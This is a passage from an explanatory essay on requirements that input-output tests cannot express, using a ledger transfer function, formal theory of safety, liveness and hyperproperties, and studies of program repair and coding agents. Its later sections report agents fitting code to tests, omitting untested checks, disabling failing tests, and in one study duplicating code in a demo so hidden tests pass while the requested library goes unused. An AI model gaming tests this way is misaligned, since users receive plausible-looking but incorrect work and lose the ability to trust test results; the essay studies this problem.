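# Requirements that input-output tests cannot express

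## What an input-output test states and what it leaves open

A software test is a small program that runs another program and checks what comes out. The simplest kind, an input-output test, runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The test contains the expected result, so a machine can repeat the check at any time without a human reader, as Monperrus (2026) points out in *Knowledge as Code*. Programmers gather a project's tests into a finite test suite and run it after each change. If the suite passes, they take that as evidence that the change works and that nothing else broke.

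Much of what people want from software can't be expressed as one input paired with one output. A bank, for example, wants no transfer ever to create money, whatever the amounts. Programmers' tests have always had this gap, and programmers have filled much of it with their own knowledge of what the code was for. Now coding agents write much of the code. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. It produces a patch, which is a set of proposed edits to a codebase, and the person who receives the patch often has little besides the test results to evaluate it.

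### A transfer function and its three tests

In this example, a ledger records a whole-number balance for each account. The function `transfer(ledger, source, target, amount)` moves an amount from one account to another and returns the two new balances. Its three tests each start with 100 in the source account and 50 in the target.

| Amount moved | Expected source balance | Expected target balance |
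|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 80 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | 0 | 150 |

These are sensible tests: an ordinary case, then the two extremes of moving nothing and moving everything. Most programmers would write something like this to pass them:

```python
def transfer(ledger, source, target, amount):
    ledger[source] -= amount
    ledger[target] += amount
    return ledger[source], ledger[target]
```

The following version passes them too:

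```python
ANSWERS = {30: (70, 80), 0: (100, 50), 100: (0, 150)}

def transfer(ledger, source, target, amount):
    ledger[source], ledger[target] = ANSWERS[amount]
    return ledger[source], ledger[target]
```

This version is a lookup table that crashes if anyone moves 31. If the source account holds 500 and the destination holds 50, moving 30 sets the balances to 70 and 80, and 400 units of money vanish. Nobody who read the code would accept it, but the test suite alone gives no reason to prefer the other version.

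Less absurd code also passes the three tests despite being wrong. The plain version above lets a customer with a balance of 100 transfer 200 and end at minus 100. Another natural version reads both balances and then writes both back. When an account with a balance of 100 transfers 30 to itself, this version leaves it with 130.

A small case shows exactly how little a list of examples determines about a function. Suppose a function takes one of 256 possible inputs and returns a single bit, 0 or 1. A table with 256 rows describes it completely, and since each row can hold either bit, there are 2^256 such functions. Twenty tests on different inputs fix 20 rows and leave 236 free, so 2^236 functions pass all of them, a number with 72 digits. Each test on a new input halves the number of remaining functions, so two are still left after 255 tests. The suite for `transfer` lists only three of the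 2^192 possible input combinations, if the two balances and the amount are 64-bit numbers.

The count overstates the danger in practice because it treats every table as equally likely. People and language models don't write programs by filling in rows at random. They tend towards short general rules, and the short rule that fits three well-chosen examples is often the right one. But our confidence in the code then comes from what we know about its author, since the three passing tests would look the same whoever wrote it.

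### How coding agents use tests

An agent works in a loop. It issues an action, such as a search, a file edit or a shell command, reads the output, and chooses the next action. Test results are one of the outputs it reads. Anthropic's guide to its agent Claude Code says that Claude does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. Without a check, according to the guide, "looks done" is the only signal available, and the user has to notice every mistake. Users can also add a Stop hook, a script that runs the tests when the agent tries to finish and keeps it working if they fail. Claude Code overrides the hook after eight blocks in a row, so a session can still end with failing tests.

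For bug fixes, Anthropic's training course recommends that the agent first write a failing test that reproduces the bug. The user then commits the test, and the agent tries to make it pass without being allowed to edit it.

Some developers train their models to work towards passing tests. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) reports that codex-1, the model behind the Codex agent at launch, was trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks and can "iteratively run tests until it receives a passing result". This behaviour is useful, but it can also lead a model to neglect requirements the tests don't cover.

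Agents also write their own tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs in which six models that led a public leaderboard in December 2025 tried to repair Python projects. With the ordinary prompt, Kimi K2 Thinking created new test files on 97.6% of tasks and GPT-5.2 on 2.4%, yet GPT-5.2 solved more of the tasks (71.8% against 63.4%). When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it again solved 359 of the 500 tasks, including 27 it had failed before, but it failed 27 it had previously solved.

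Five of the models wrote enough tests to compare. In each of them, between 51.5% and 59.7% of the assertions (the statements that check something) required an exact expected value. Roughly a fifth checked a general property, such as whether a key is present in a table. So when these agents tested their own work, they mostly added more input-output pairs, which are the kind of test the lookup table can pass. These models are a year old, and newer ones may write different tests.

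A high score does not show how much an agent tested. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the actions in 143,209 recorded runs, including runs by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same tools and solved nearly the same share of tasks. Every pair differed measurably in the number of actions, the share of time spent exploring the code or the number of test runs. Agents also do not always leave a test suite behind. Monperrus examined the work of his own agents from February to October 2026 and found that about a fifth of the code lines they kept were tests. The agents had standing instructions that asked for tests. Of the 41 repositories that agents had written entirely, 33 had no test suite.

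### How benchmarks use tests

Researchers who compare coding agents also rely on tests to decide which patches count as successes. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, set the pattern. They collected 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects, each based on a bug report or feature request that a human contributor had already dealt with. The model receives the report and the codebase as it stood before the human fix, and it returns a patch. The benchmark applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

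- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place. Every task has at least one, and 40% of tasks have two or more.
- Pass-to-pass tests, also known as regression tests, pass both before and after the fix. They check that existing behaviour survives. A task has a median of 51 further tests for this purpose.

Suppose an earlier version of `transfer` refused to empty an account. The test that moves 100 would then be the fail-to-pass test for the repair, and the other two would check that the repair did not break what already worked. The patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) adds that the model does not see these tests, which makes them held-out tests. The agent may run the project's existing suite and anything it writes itself, but not the tests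 that score it.

Holding tests out makes it much harder to pass them with a lookup table, but they still check only the examples they contain. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a patch "plausible" when it passes a given suite and "correct" only when it meets the requirement across the whole range of intended use. A fail-to-pass test may capture only one example of the behaviour requested in the issue report. Regression tests protect only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and a benchmark may not run all of them. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) notes that this benchmark, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench screened by human reviewers, runs only the tests in files touched by the human contributor's test changes. A patch can therefore break something those tests don't cover and still count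 as a success.

In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built a formal specification for each of those 500 tasks. A formal specification states the required behaviour precisely enough for a machine to check a proof that code meets it on every input the specification allows. They then examined patches by Claude Opus 4.8. A quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still had counterexamples, inputs on which the code did the wrong thing. This figure depends on the specifications being right, and they acknowledge that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what people informally want. It also describes only one model, which Anthropic has since followed with Opus 5. Still, the tests came from the projects' own developers, and human reviewers had vetted the tasks.

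Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from the screened subset that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. The rate for the whole benchmark must be lower, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass.

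### What the ledger's owner also wants

The owner of the ledger would agree with all three tests for `transfer`, and would also expect the following:

- Money is conserved: no transfer changes the total of all balances.
- No transfer overdraws an account.
- Accounts other than the source and target stay untouched.
- Balances come out right when several transfers run at the same time.
- Transfers stay fast on a ledger with millions of accounts.
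- Only an account's owner can move money out of it.
- Another programmer can change the code later without great cost or risk.

People often say that input-output tests "cannot express" such requirements, a phrase that covers three different difficulties. Formal theory makes finer distinctions, but this rough division helps in choosing a remedy.

Conservation and the ban on overdrafts are difficult to express as tests because they cover more inputs than anyone can list. It is easy to test a single case, such as trying to move 200 out of an account that holds 100 and expecting a refusal, but no list of cases can state that the rule holds for every input. A programmer can get closer by writing down the rule itself and having a machine check it on many inputs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) ranks the options by how much they can express. Input-output examples are at the bottom, code contracts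 (conditions that must hold whenever a piece of code runs) are above them, and complete formal specifications, from which a tool can generate provably correct code, are at the top.

Other requirements concern things that never appear in the returned value. The three tests compare two numbers, which don't show what happened to a third account or how long the call took. The lookup table could return the stored pair without touching the ledger, and it would still pass even though no money had moved. A test can cover these requirements by comparing the whole ledger before and after the call, or by timing the call. *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, similarly uses tests that check printed output, exit codes (the number a program reports when it ends) and changes to the file system.

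Testing the rule about the account's owner requires exercising the system around the function, because `transfer` has no argument for who is calling and so no choice of arguments can represent a thief. With simultaneous transfers, the balances may go wrong only under certain orderings of the steps. There are too many orderings to list, and the ordering is neither an argument nor a returned value.

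Input-output tests cannot measure how easy code is to change, because ease of change is not behaviour. Two versions of `transfer` could give the same results at the same speed under all conditions, even if one has four clear lines and the other has four hundred lines of special cases. No run can tell them apart, so someone has to read the code or try to change it to choose between them. Better test design does help with unlisted inputs and with effects outside the returned value, and later sections show how much.

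## Sorting requirements by what a test could show

Before writing a check for a requirement on the owner's list, it helps to ask what observation, made in a finite time, would prove that the program breaks it. One account at minus 100 proves that the program breaks the ban on overdrafts. But no such observation can prove that it breaks a requirement that every transfer eventually completes, because a transfer that has hung for an hour may still finish in the next minute. Computer scientists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly to learn how to prove programs correct. Their answers also separate the requirements that tests can show to be broken from those that tests can show to be met, and few requirements are in both groups.

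### Safety and liveness

In this theory, a run is one execution of a program, written as a sequence of states. Each state records everything that matters at one moment, which for the ledger means all the balances and how far each transfer has got. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat every run as infinitely long. When a program stops, its run repeats the last state forever, so the same definitions cover both functions that return and servers that never stop.

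A property is a set of runs, namely the acceptable ones. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens. For the formal version, let σ be an infinite run, σᵢ its first i states, and β any infinite continuation. P is a safety property if

∀σ: σ ∉ P ⇒ (∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P)

So if a run breaks the rule, it does so at a definite point, and nothing later can undo the violation. For example, if an account's balance is minus 100 in the fifth state, the first five states prove that the program broke the ban on overdrafts, even if a deposit arrives in the sixth.

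The plain version of `transfer` takes 30 from the source one line before it adds 30 to the target, so the ledger is briefly 30 short. The owner doesn't mind that and requires the total to be unchanged only in states where no transfer is in progress. This narrower requirement is still a safety property.

A liveness property means that something good eventually happens. With α for any finite sequence of states, P is a liveness property if

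∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

Some continuation of a run would still satisfy the rule, however badly the run has gone so far. The definition allows any continuation, including ones this program could never produce. That suits a tester who doesn't know how the program works and so can't rule any of them out.

"Every transfer eventually completes" is a liveness property, and so is termination. Edsger Dijkstra had argued that fairness, roughly the requirement that no process waits for ever for its turn, is meaningless. In *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, Schneider and Lamport (1988) replied that his argument would make termination meaningless too, because nobody can refute the claim that a program terminates by watching it for a finite time.

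Some liveness properties can't be settled by finite observation, even for a single run. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the example of a rule that every request is eventually acknowledged. Whatever has happened so far, the run could still satisfy the rule through an endless series of acknowledgements or break it through an endless series of unanswered requests. The rule "this transfer eventually completes" is easier, since an observer can confirm it as soon as the transfer completes, though only for that transfer in that run.

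A program can satisfy safety properties by doing nothing, as Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) points out for systems in general. Lamport's *Liveness* gives the example of mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes are never in a critical section of code at once, which holds if no process ever enters. Similarly, a `transfer` function that refuses every request never overdraws an account, loses money or touches a third party's balance. A coding agent given only rules of this kind could satisfy them all without writing a working function.

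Most real requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, "every transfer completes correctly" means that no transfer completes with wrong balances (safety) and that every transfer completes (liveness). A version of `transfer` that hangs on odd amounts could satisfy the safety part, and a version that returns immediately without moving money satisfies the liveness part.

Alpern and Schneider proved that such a split always exists: every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea fits in a few lines:

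- Given a property P, let S contain every run that never passes a point of no return, meaning that each of its finite beginnings could still continue into a run in P. S is a safety property, because any run outside it has a hopeless beginning.
- Let L contain the runs in P together with all the runs outside S. A run that belongs to both S and L must then be in P.
- L is a liveness property. A finite beginning can either still continue into P, which lies inside L, or it is already hopeless, and then all its continuations lie outside S and so inside L.

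*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), by the same two researchers, gives a mechanical procedure for splitting any requirement written as a certain kind of automaton into a safety half and a liveness half. For "the program stops with the right answer", the safety half is "if the program stops, the answer is right". A tester can look for violations of the safety half and deal with the liveness half some other way.

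### Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

The usual way to test a requirement that something eventually happens is to set a time limit. "Every transfer completes within two seconds" is a safety property, provided that the state includes a clock, because a transfer still unfinished after two seconds has visibly broken the rule. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) discusses how the requirement of an eventual response, a classic liveness property, behaves much like a safety property once the response has a fixed deadline. Programmers rely on this when they give a test a timeout, because otherwise a test of a function that hangs would never fail.

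*From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, shows how the conversion works when time moves in steps. "The transfer completes within k steps" is shorthand for saying that it has completed now, or after one step, or after two, and so on up to k. This list is finite, so a tester can check every case on it.

But someone has to choose k in advance. The right value often depends on a system that nobody has built yet, and it may change when the system does. A two-second limit also fails a transfer that takes three seconds, although the original requirement allowed that.

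A system can satisfy "eventually" on every run even though no single deadline holds for all runs. Kupferman and colleagues give a small example, which we can picture as a service that is up, may go down once at any time, and then comes back up for good. The service is eventually up for good on every run, but for any deadline k, there is a run in which the interruption comes after k. A transfer that waits for another bank's reply could be like this if the reply always comes but may take any length of time.

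Often the loss matters little, because people rarely want a bare "eventually". Kupferman and colleagues note that designers tend to read it as "within some reasonable time", and a system that satisfies it with no limit on the wait is often unacceptable. They also study a compromise in which the wait must have a limit but nobody has to specify it. Testing can't refute that requirement either, since the limit may always be larger than the longest wait anyone has seen.

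Deadlines also need suitable test conditions. TigerBeetle's developers test their distributed database in a simulator that at every tick may crash or restart a machine, lose a network packet or corrupt a disk operation. This works well for safety properties but, according to TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023), does not check all liveness properties, so they added a separate mode for those. Constant random faults could hide a problem because a random restart may free a cluster that would otherwise have stayed stuck.

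### Requirements on several runs together

Some requirements can be checked only by comparing runs. Suppose that customers who send money must not learn the recipient's balance, but the bank's app shows the sender whatever our `transfer` function returns, which is both new balances. A customer with 100 sends 30 and sees 70 and 80. This run alone can't show whether the app leaked the recipient's balance, because an app that always displayed 80 would produce the same screen and reveal nothing. The leak shows only when we compare this run with a second one, in which the recipient starts with 90 instead of 50 and the sender sees 120.

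*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements like this. A property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, each of which is the complete behaviour of one acceptable program. Every property has an equivalent hyperproperty, but some hyperproperties have no equivalent property.

Their main example is noninterference, the rule that the actions of users with access to secrets must not affect what other users see. *A temporal logic of security* (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013) defines a related rule, observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to an ordinary user at the start continue to look the same to that user. Two runs that look the same to the user at the start and later look different prove a violation.

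Some security requirements are ordinary safety properties, which a single run can refute. For example, a system violates "Only an account's owner can move money out of it" if a stranger's request to do so succeeds even once.

A hyperproperty is k-safety if any violation can be proved with at most k runs, each observed for a finite time. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1, and observational determinism is 2-safety. For larger values of k, Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. The system must never output all the shares, even across separate runs. If each run reveals a different share, a tester needs k runs to prove a violation.

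Choosing test runs cleverly can't always reduce the number needed. *A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) compares this to checking whether a curve is a circle. A circle passes through almost any three points, so three samples won't refute the claim, but a fourth may.

Clarkson and Schneider also proved that a k-safety requirement on one program is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. A test can therefore run two copies of the program with different recipient balances and compare the sender's screens.

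A requirement on average response time is harder to test. Suppose the owner wants transfers to take less than one second on average, over all runs. A transfer that takes ten seconds doesn't break this requirement, because faster ones may bring the average down. The same is true of any finite number of slow transfers, so no finite set of runs can refute the requirement. Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperliveness, by analogy with liveness.

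The owner could instead ask for a maximum time per transfer, which is an ordinary safety property, or accept a statistical answer. Torabi Dashti and Basin give the example of a rule that slot machines must pay out 95% of what they take. No test refutes this rule outright, but testers can design a test with a known margin of error.

### Obligations and prohibitions

The definitions so far concern when a violation becomes visible. Torabi Dashti and Basin ask a more general question about black-box testing, in which the tester can supply inputs and see outputs but not how the program produces them. In their simplest model, a program is a set of input-output pairs, and a requirement is a set of acceptable programs. One input may appear with several outputs, because a program may behave differently on different occasions.

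They then distinguish two kinds of requirement by what happens when a program gains or loses behaviours:

- A prohibition survives the loss of behaviours. If a program satisfies it, so does any program that does only some of the same things. "No transfer overdraws an account" is a prohibition.
- An obligation survives the gain of behaviours. If a program satisfies it, so does any program that does the same things and more. "The program can move 30 from an account with 100" is an obligation.

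A requirement's wording doesn't determine whether it is an obligation or a prohibition. "The program is forbidden to do nothing" is an obligation, because extra behaviour can never break it. "Every transfer eventually completes" sounds like an obligation, but it is a prohibition on runs in which some transfer never completes, so deleting runs can't break it.

Many requirements combine a prohibition with an obligation. For example, "exactly one output for each input" prohibits more than one output and requires at least one. Other requirements can't be divided this way, such as a privacy rule that each output must be possible for at least two different inputs. Adding one behaviour to a program can break this rule, and adding another can repair it. Black-box tests can never prove that a program violates it.

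The central result, Theorem 1, is that black-box tests can refute only prohibitions. Tests can refute a requirement R exactly when every program that violates R can produce some observation that no program satisfying R could produce.

1. Take a program A that satisfies R, and a program B that has only some of A's behaviours.
2. Suppose B violates R. Then B can produce an observation that no program satisfying R could produce.
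3. But A has all of B's behaviours, so A could produce the same observation. Since A satisfies R, this is a contradiction.
4. So B satisfies R after all. Losing behaviours never breaks R, which makes R a prohibition.

It follows that no test can refute an obligation, except trivial ones that all programs satisfy or none do (Lemma 5). If a test could refute an obligation, the obligation would also be a prohibition. Adding every possible behaviour to a program that satisfies the requirement gives a "chaos" program, which still satisfies it because gaining behaviours can't break an obligation. Every other program is the chaos program with some behaviours missing, and losing behaviours can't break a prohibition. So if any program satisfies the requirement, all do, which makes the requirement trivial.

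Conversely, no test can confirm a nontrivial prohibition (Lemma 6). Whatever a tester sees, the program might be the chaos program, which can produce any observation and also does everything forbidden. So even if `transfer` correctly refuses a thousand overdrafts, the tester can't conclude that it never overdraws.

Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent, because programs have far too many inputs to try. That reason would not apply to the function in the previous section, whose 256 inputs can all be tested. Torabi Dashti and Basin say that tests can show the presence of behaviours but never their absence, "even if an infinite number of tests were allowed". Their version does apply to that function, because a program that has answered correctly for every input may still answer differently the next time.

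Their version also shows that tests can prove some things, contrary to a common belief. If the "bug" is a missing feature, Dijkstra's statement is reversed, since one successful run proves that the feature exists, but no number of failed attempts proves that it doesn't. Their example is a magic 8-ball, a fortune-telling toy, that must be able to answer "ask again later". Seeing that answer once proves that it can. This is also why fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, is good at finding crashes but rarely reveals that a developer forgot to implement something.

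Theorem 1 puts no limit on how long the tester may watch, so a tester could refute "every transfer eventually completes" by watching one transfer hang forever. Lemma 7 deals with realistic testers, who see only finite beginnings of finitely many runs. They can refute a property of runs exactly when it is a safety property, and they can't confirm any nontrivial property.

### Why an ordinary test assumes determinism

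This seems to conflict with everyday practice. The first test of `transfer` moves 30 and expects 70 and 80. Suppose the function returns 70 and 79. A programmer would say it has a bug. But if the requirement is the obligation that the program can return 70 and 80 for this input, then by Lemma 5 the test has refuted nothing, because the next call might return the right pair.

Programmers are still usually right to call it a bug, because they assume that the program always gives some output and is deterministic, meaning that it never gives two different outputs for the same input. Under these assumptions, one wrong answer proves that the program will never give the right answer for that input. The obligation therefore becomes a prohibition on returning anything except 70 and 80 for this input.

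If the owner intended this prohibition from the start, one wrong answer shows that the function violates it, whether or not the function is deterministic. One right answer shows only that the function can return 70 and 80. Concluding that it always will requires assuming that the function is deterministic.

The assumption would be absurd for some machines. Torabi Dashti and Basin contrast a coffee machine with a slot machine. A coffee machine that takes a coin and gives no coffee is broken. A slot machine must be able to produce a winning combination, but producing a losing one doesn't show that it violates this requirement.

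Tests can't establish determinism either. It prohibits a program from giving different outputs for the same input, so two conflicting results refute it, but no number of matching results can confirm it. Programmers sometimes discover this through "flaky" tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code. Torabi Dashti and Basin recommend either justifying the assumption of determinism by other means, such as analysing the code, or reporting it along with the test results.

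The assumption is reasonable when `transfer` runs alone, because its result depends only on its arguments and the ledger, not on a clock or random numbers. The assumption can fail when transfers run at the same time, because the order of their steps may change the result. Engineers can sometimes remove the problem by controlling everything that varies. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) describes a method that runs the real database code in a single process with simulated time and replaces the storage and network with controllable substitutes.

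For systems that must remain nondeterministic, testers can make the weaker assumption that the program chooses fairly among its possible behaviours. Enough repetitions of a test will then reveal them all, but the tester still has to justify how many repetitions are enough.

### What reading the code adds

These limits apply to people who only watch a program run, and someone who reads the code can learn more. The plain version of `transfer` assigns new values only to `ledger[source]` and `ledger[target]`, so a reader can conclude from two lines that it leaves all other accounts alone for every possible input, which no number of runs could prove. This conclusion depends on `ledger` being an ordinary Python dictionary, since a programmer can define an object that does other things when code assigns to it.

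Static analysis tools do similar reasoning automatically. Some compute a list of everything a program can do, and possibly more. If the list contains no forbidden behaviour, the program satisfies the prohibition, and if a required behaviour is missing, the program violates the obligation. Black-box tests cannot establish either result. However, these tools can raise false alarms, because the program may never show a forbidden behaviour that is on the list.

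Access to the code doesn't by itself change what testing can show. Some fuzz testing tools use the source code to choose better inputs but still check only the program's outputs. Torabi Dashti and Basin point out that such tools still can't show that a behaviour is absent. The same is true of a coding agent that has read every file but offers only a passing test suite as evidence. The agent could support a stronger conclusion only if it gave an argument from the code that someone can check.

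### The ledger's requirements

The table below sorts the requirements on the owner's list and a few others from this section. The last column shows whether running the program could confirm the whole requirement without further assumptions. Where the entry is "no", tests can still make a violation less likely.

| Requirement | Class | What could refute it | Could a test confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|
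| Moving 30 can give 70 and 80 | Obligation | One different result, but only if the program is deterministic and always answers | Yes, with one run |
| No transfer changes the total | Safety | One completed transfer after which the total differs | No |
| No transfer overdraws an account | Safety | One transfer that leaves the source account below zero | No |
| Other accounts stay untouched | Safety | One transfer, running alone, that changes a third balance | No |
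| Balances are right after simultaneous transfers | Safety | One order of steps that ends in wrong balances | No |
| Only the owner can move money out | Safety | One run in which someone else's request succeeds | No |
| Every transfer eventually completes | Liveness | No finite observation | No |
| Every transfer completes within two seconds | Safety | One transfer still unfinished after two seconds | No |
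| Transfers take under a second on average, over all runs | Hyperliveness | No finite set of runs, though a sample gives an estimate | No |
| The sender learns nothing about the recipient's balance (observational determinism) | 2-safety | Two runs that differ only in the recipient's starting balance and look different to the sender | No |
| Another programmer can change the code cheaply and safely | Not a requirement on runs | Reading the code or trying to change it | No |

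## Why an agent working towards passing tests drops other requirements

Passing the three tests for `transfer` leaves most of the ledger owner's requirements unconfirmed, but a careful programmer could pass those tests and meet every other requirement too. We therefore can't predict that a coding agent will violate the untested requirements just because the tests don't cover them. We also need to know how the agent ends up with one passing program rather than another. All passing programs do equally well on the tests, so something else has to decide between them, often how much work each one takes.

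### Ties between programs that pass

Here is a more careful version of `transfer`. `require_owner` raises an error unless the logged-in user owns the account, and the lock makes simultaneous transfers run one at a time so they can't overwrite each other's balances.

```python
def transfer(ledger, source, target, amount):
    require_owner(current_user(), source)
    with ledger_lock:
        ledger[source] -= amount
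        ledger[target] += amount
        return ledger[source], ledger[target]
```

If the test setup logs in as the owner of the source account, this version and the plain version from the first section both pass all three tests, even though the plain version has neither a lock nor a permission check.

Any concern for cost breaks the tie. Suppose that a selection procedure picks the program p with the highest value of

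S(p) − λC(p)

Here S(p) is the share of tests that p passes, C(p) is the effort of producing p (in lines, minutes or model output), and λ is the weight given to that effort. Both programs have S = 1, so for any λ above zero the careful version scores lower, by λ times the extra effort of the lock and the check. Behaviour that the tests cover is much safer, because breaking it lowers S by at least a third of a point, and the reduced effort can't make up for that when λ is small.

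Coding agents work under pressures that have a similar effect to this formula, though they don't compute it. They have limited time and can keep only a limited amount of text in context. Many also stop once the tests pass, which tends to happen sooner if they write only the code needed to pass them.

Adding a lock or permission check also risks lowering the score, and it can't raise a score that is already 3 out of 3. If the test setup doesn't log in a user, the version with the permission check fails all three tests, while the version without it still passes. An agent that sees these failures could fix the setup or delete the check.

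This proves only that an agent can leave out the lock and still pass every test. Whether agents do so depends on the model and the task, and only evidence from finished code can show whether they do.

### Selection in training and within one task

A tie between passing programs can matter while a developer trains the model, and again while the finished model works on a task.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, and training makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A common method compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `transfer`, four careful and four plain, and an attempt scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If all eight pass, every score equals the average, so training changes nothing.

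Now suppose one careful attempt fails because its permission check rejects the test's user. The average score falls to 7/8, so each passing attempt is 1/8 above average and the failed one is 7/8 below. The four careful attempts add up to 3/8 − 7/8 = −1/2 and the four plain ones to +1/2, so this round makes plain code more likely. If this happens on thousands of tasks, the model may learn to omit such checks in general.

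The model does not change within a single task, but it uses test results to decide what to edit and when to stop. Sometimes a separate search program runs the agent repeatedly and keeps the candidate with the best score, so a tie or a misleading score can also determine which candidate is kept. Users can't change the training, but they can influence this stage by changing the tests, the instructions or the way they choose between candidates.

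An agent that omits a lock may have learned to do so in training, or it may have inferred from the task that only the tests matter. Studies of trained models rarely separate these two causes. Agents sometimes also tamper with the tests, for example by disabling one that fails, but the tie-breaking argument applies even when they leave every test intact.

### Program repair before language models

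Early program repair tools had little besides tests to guide their choice of fix. GenProg, for example, edits a faulty program by deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the same program, and accepts a result that passes the tests. Its developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 bugs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Of the 414 patches that GenProg had reported, only 110 gave the right output on the tests. Faulty test scripts had accepted the others, often because they checked only that the program exited normally. Of those 110 patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, for example by removing a block of code or returning early from a function. GenProg had correctly repaired two of the 105 bugs.

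In a typical case, one test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. Some of the bugs were in safety checks that raised false alarms. A test caught the false alarm, but no test covered real danger, and the tools deleted the check. In libtiff, an image-processing library, this reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. The equivalent for `transfer` would be a permission check that wrongly blocks the account's owner. Deleting the check would make the owner's test pass but would also give everyone else access.

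Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much the more elaborate tools gained from their search. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. They also reran GenProg with added tests that exposed its bad patches. It found new bad patches for two bugs, and after they added tests for those, it found no more patches. The added tests excluded the bad patches, but GenProg had no way to find correct patches to replace them.

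Also in 2015, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem on faulty versions of six small programs from a university course. Each program had two independent test suites, so the repair tools could use one while the researchers kept the other for scoring. The median GenProg patch passed all the tests it was built on and 75% of the held-out tests. The researchers called this overfitting, the machine-learning term for a model that fits its training data but does worse on new data. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break held-out tests than to fix them. The students who wrote the programs also overfitted when they fixed their own bugs, and the tools did no worse than the students.

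Language models have the same problem, although to a smaller extent. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, used 449 Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the human-screened part of the SWE-bench benchmark. For each bug report, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. For GPT-4o the figure was 33.0%. When the models then revised code and tests against each other, Claude's rate rose to 25.5%, although the revisions also solved a net four more tasks.

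These rates probably overstate how narrowly the models fitted their code to the visible tests, because a model also wrote those tests and some were wrong. When the models could see the benchmark's real fail-to-pass tests, only 5.8% of the Claude patches that passed them broke the hidden regression tests. Both models are also much less capable than current ones. Still, better models can't remove the cause entirely. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is a structural consequence of using tests in place of a full specification.

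### A library that the tests never touched

The most direct evidence about coding agents comes from *Building to the Test*, a June 2026 Microsoft study by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz. They asked agents to rebuild a data table from Microsoft's Fluent UI collection in a different web framework. Users can select and sort the table's rows, resize its columns and move around it with the keyboard. In the task description, they asked for a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out a single large demo. They ran GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

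The researchers had 222 hidden tests that operate the table in a browser and check, for example, that clicking a column header twice sorts the column in descending order. A browser can't display a library by itself, so the tests run on a demo application, which is supposed to use the library. The original table passes all 222. Each model did three runs in each of three conditions, for a total of 18:

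- **No tests.** The agents checked their work in their own way, and the researchers ran the tests afterwards.
- **Tests with a warning.** The agents could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The instructions called them "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning.** The agents had the same access. The instructions told them to verify their work with the tests and left out some of the guidance on how to proceed.

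A test score can't show whether the demo uses the library or duplicates its behaviour. The researchers therefore audited four parts of each library: selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. A part failed if the library had no working code for it, or if the demo duplicated that code and left the library's version unused.

| Model | Condition | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Parts that failed the audit in each run (of 4) |
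|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests with a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
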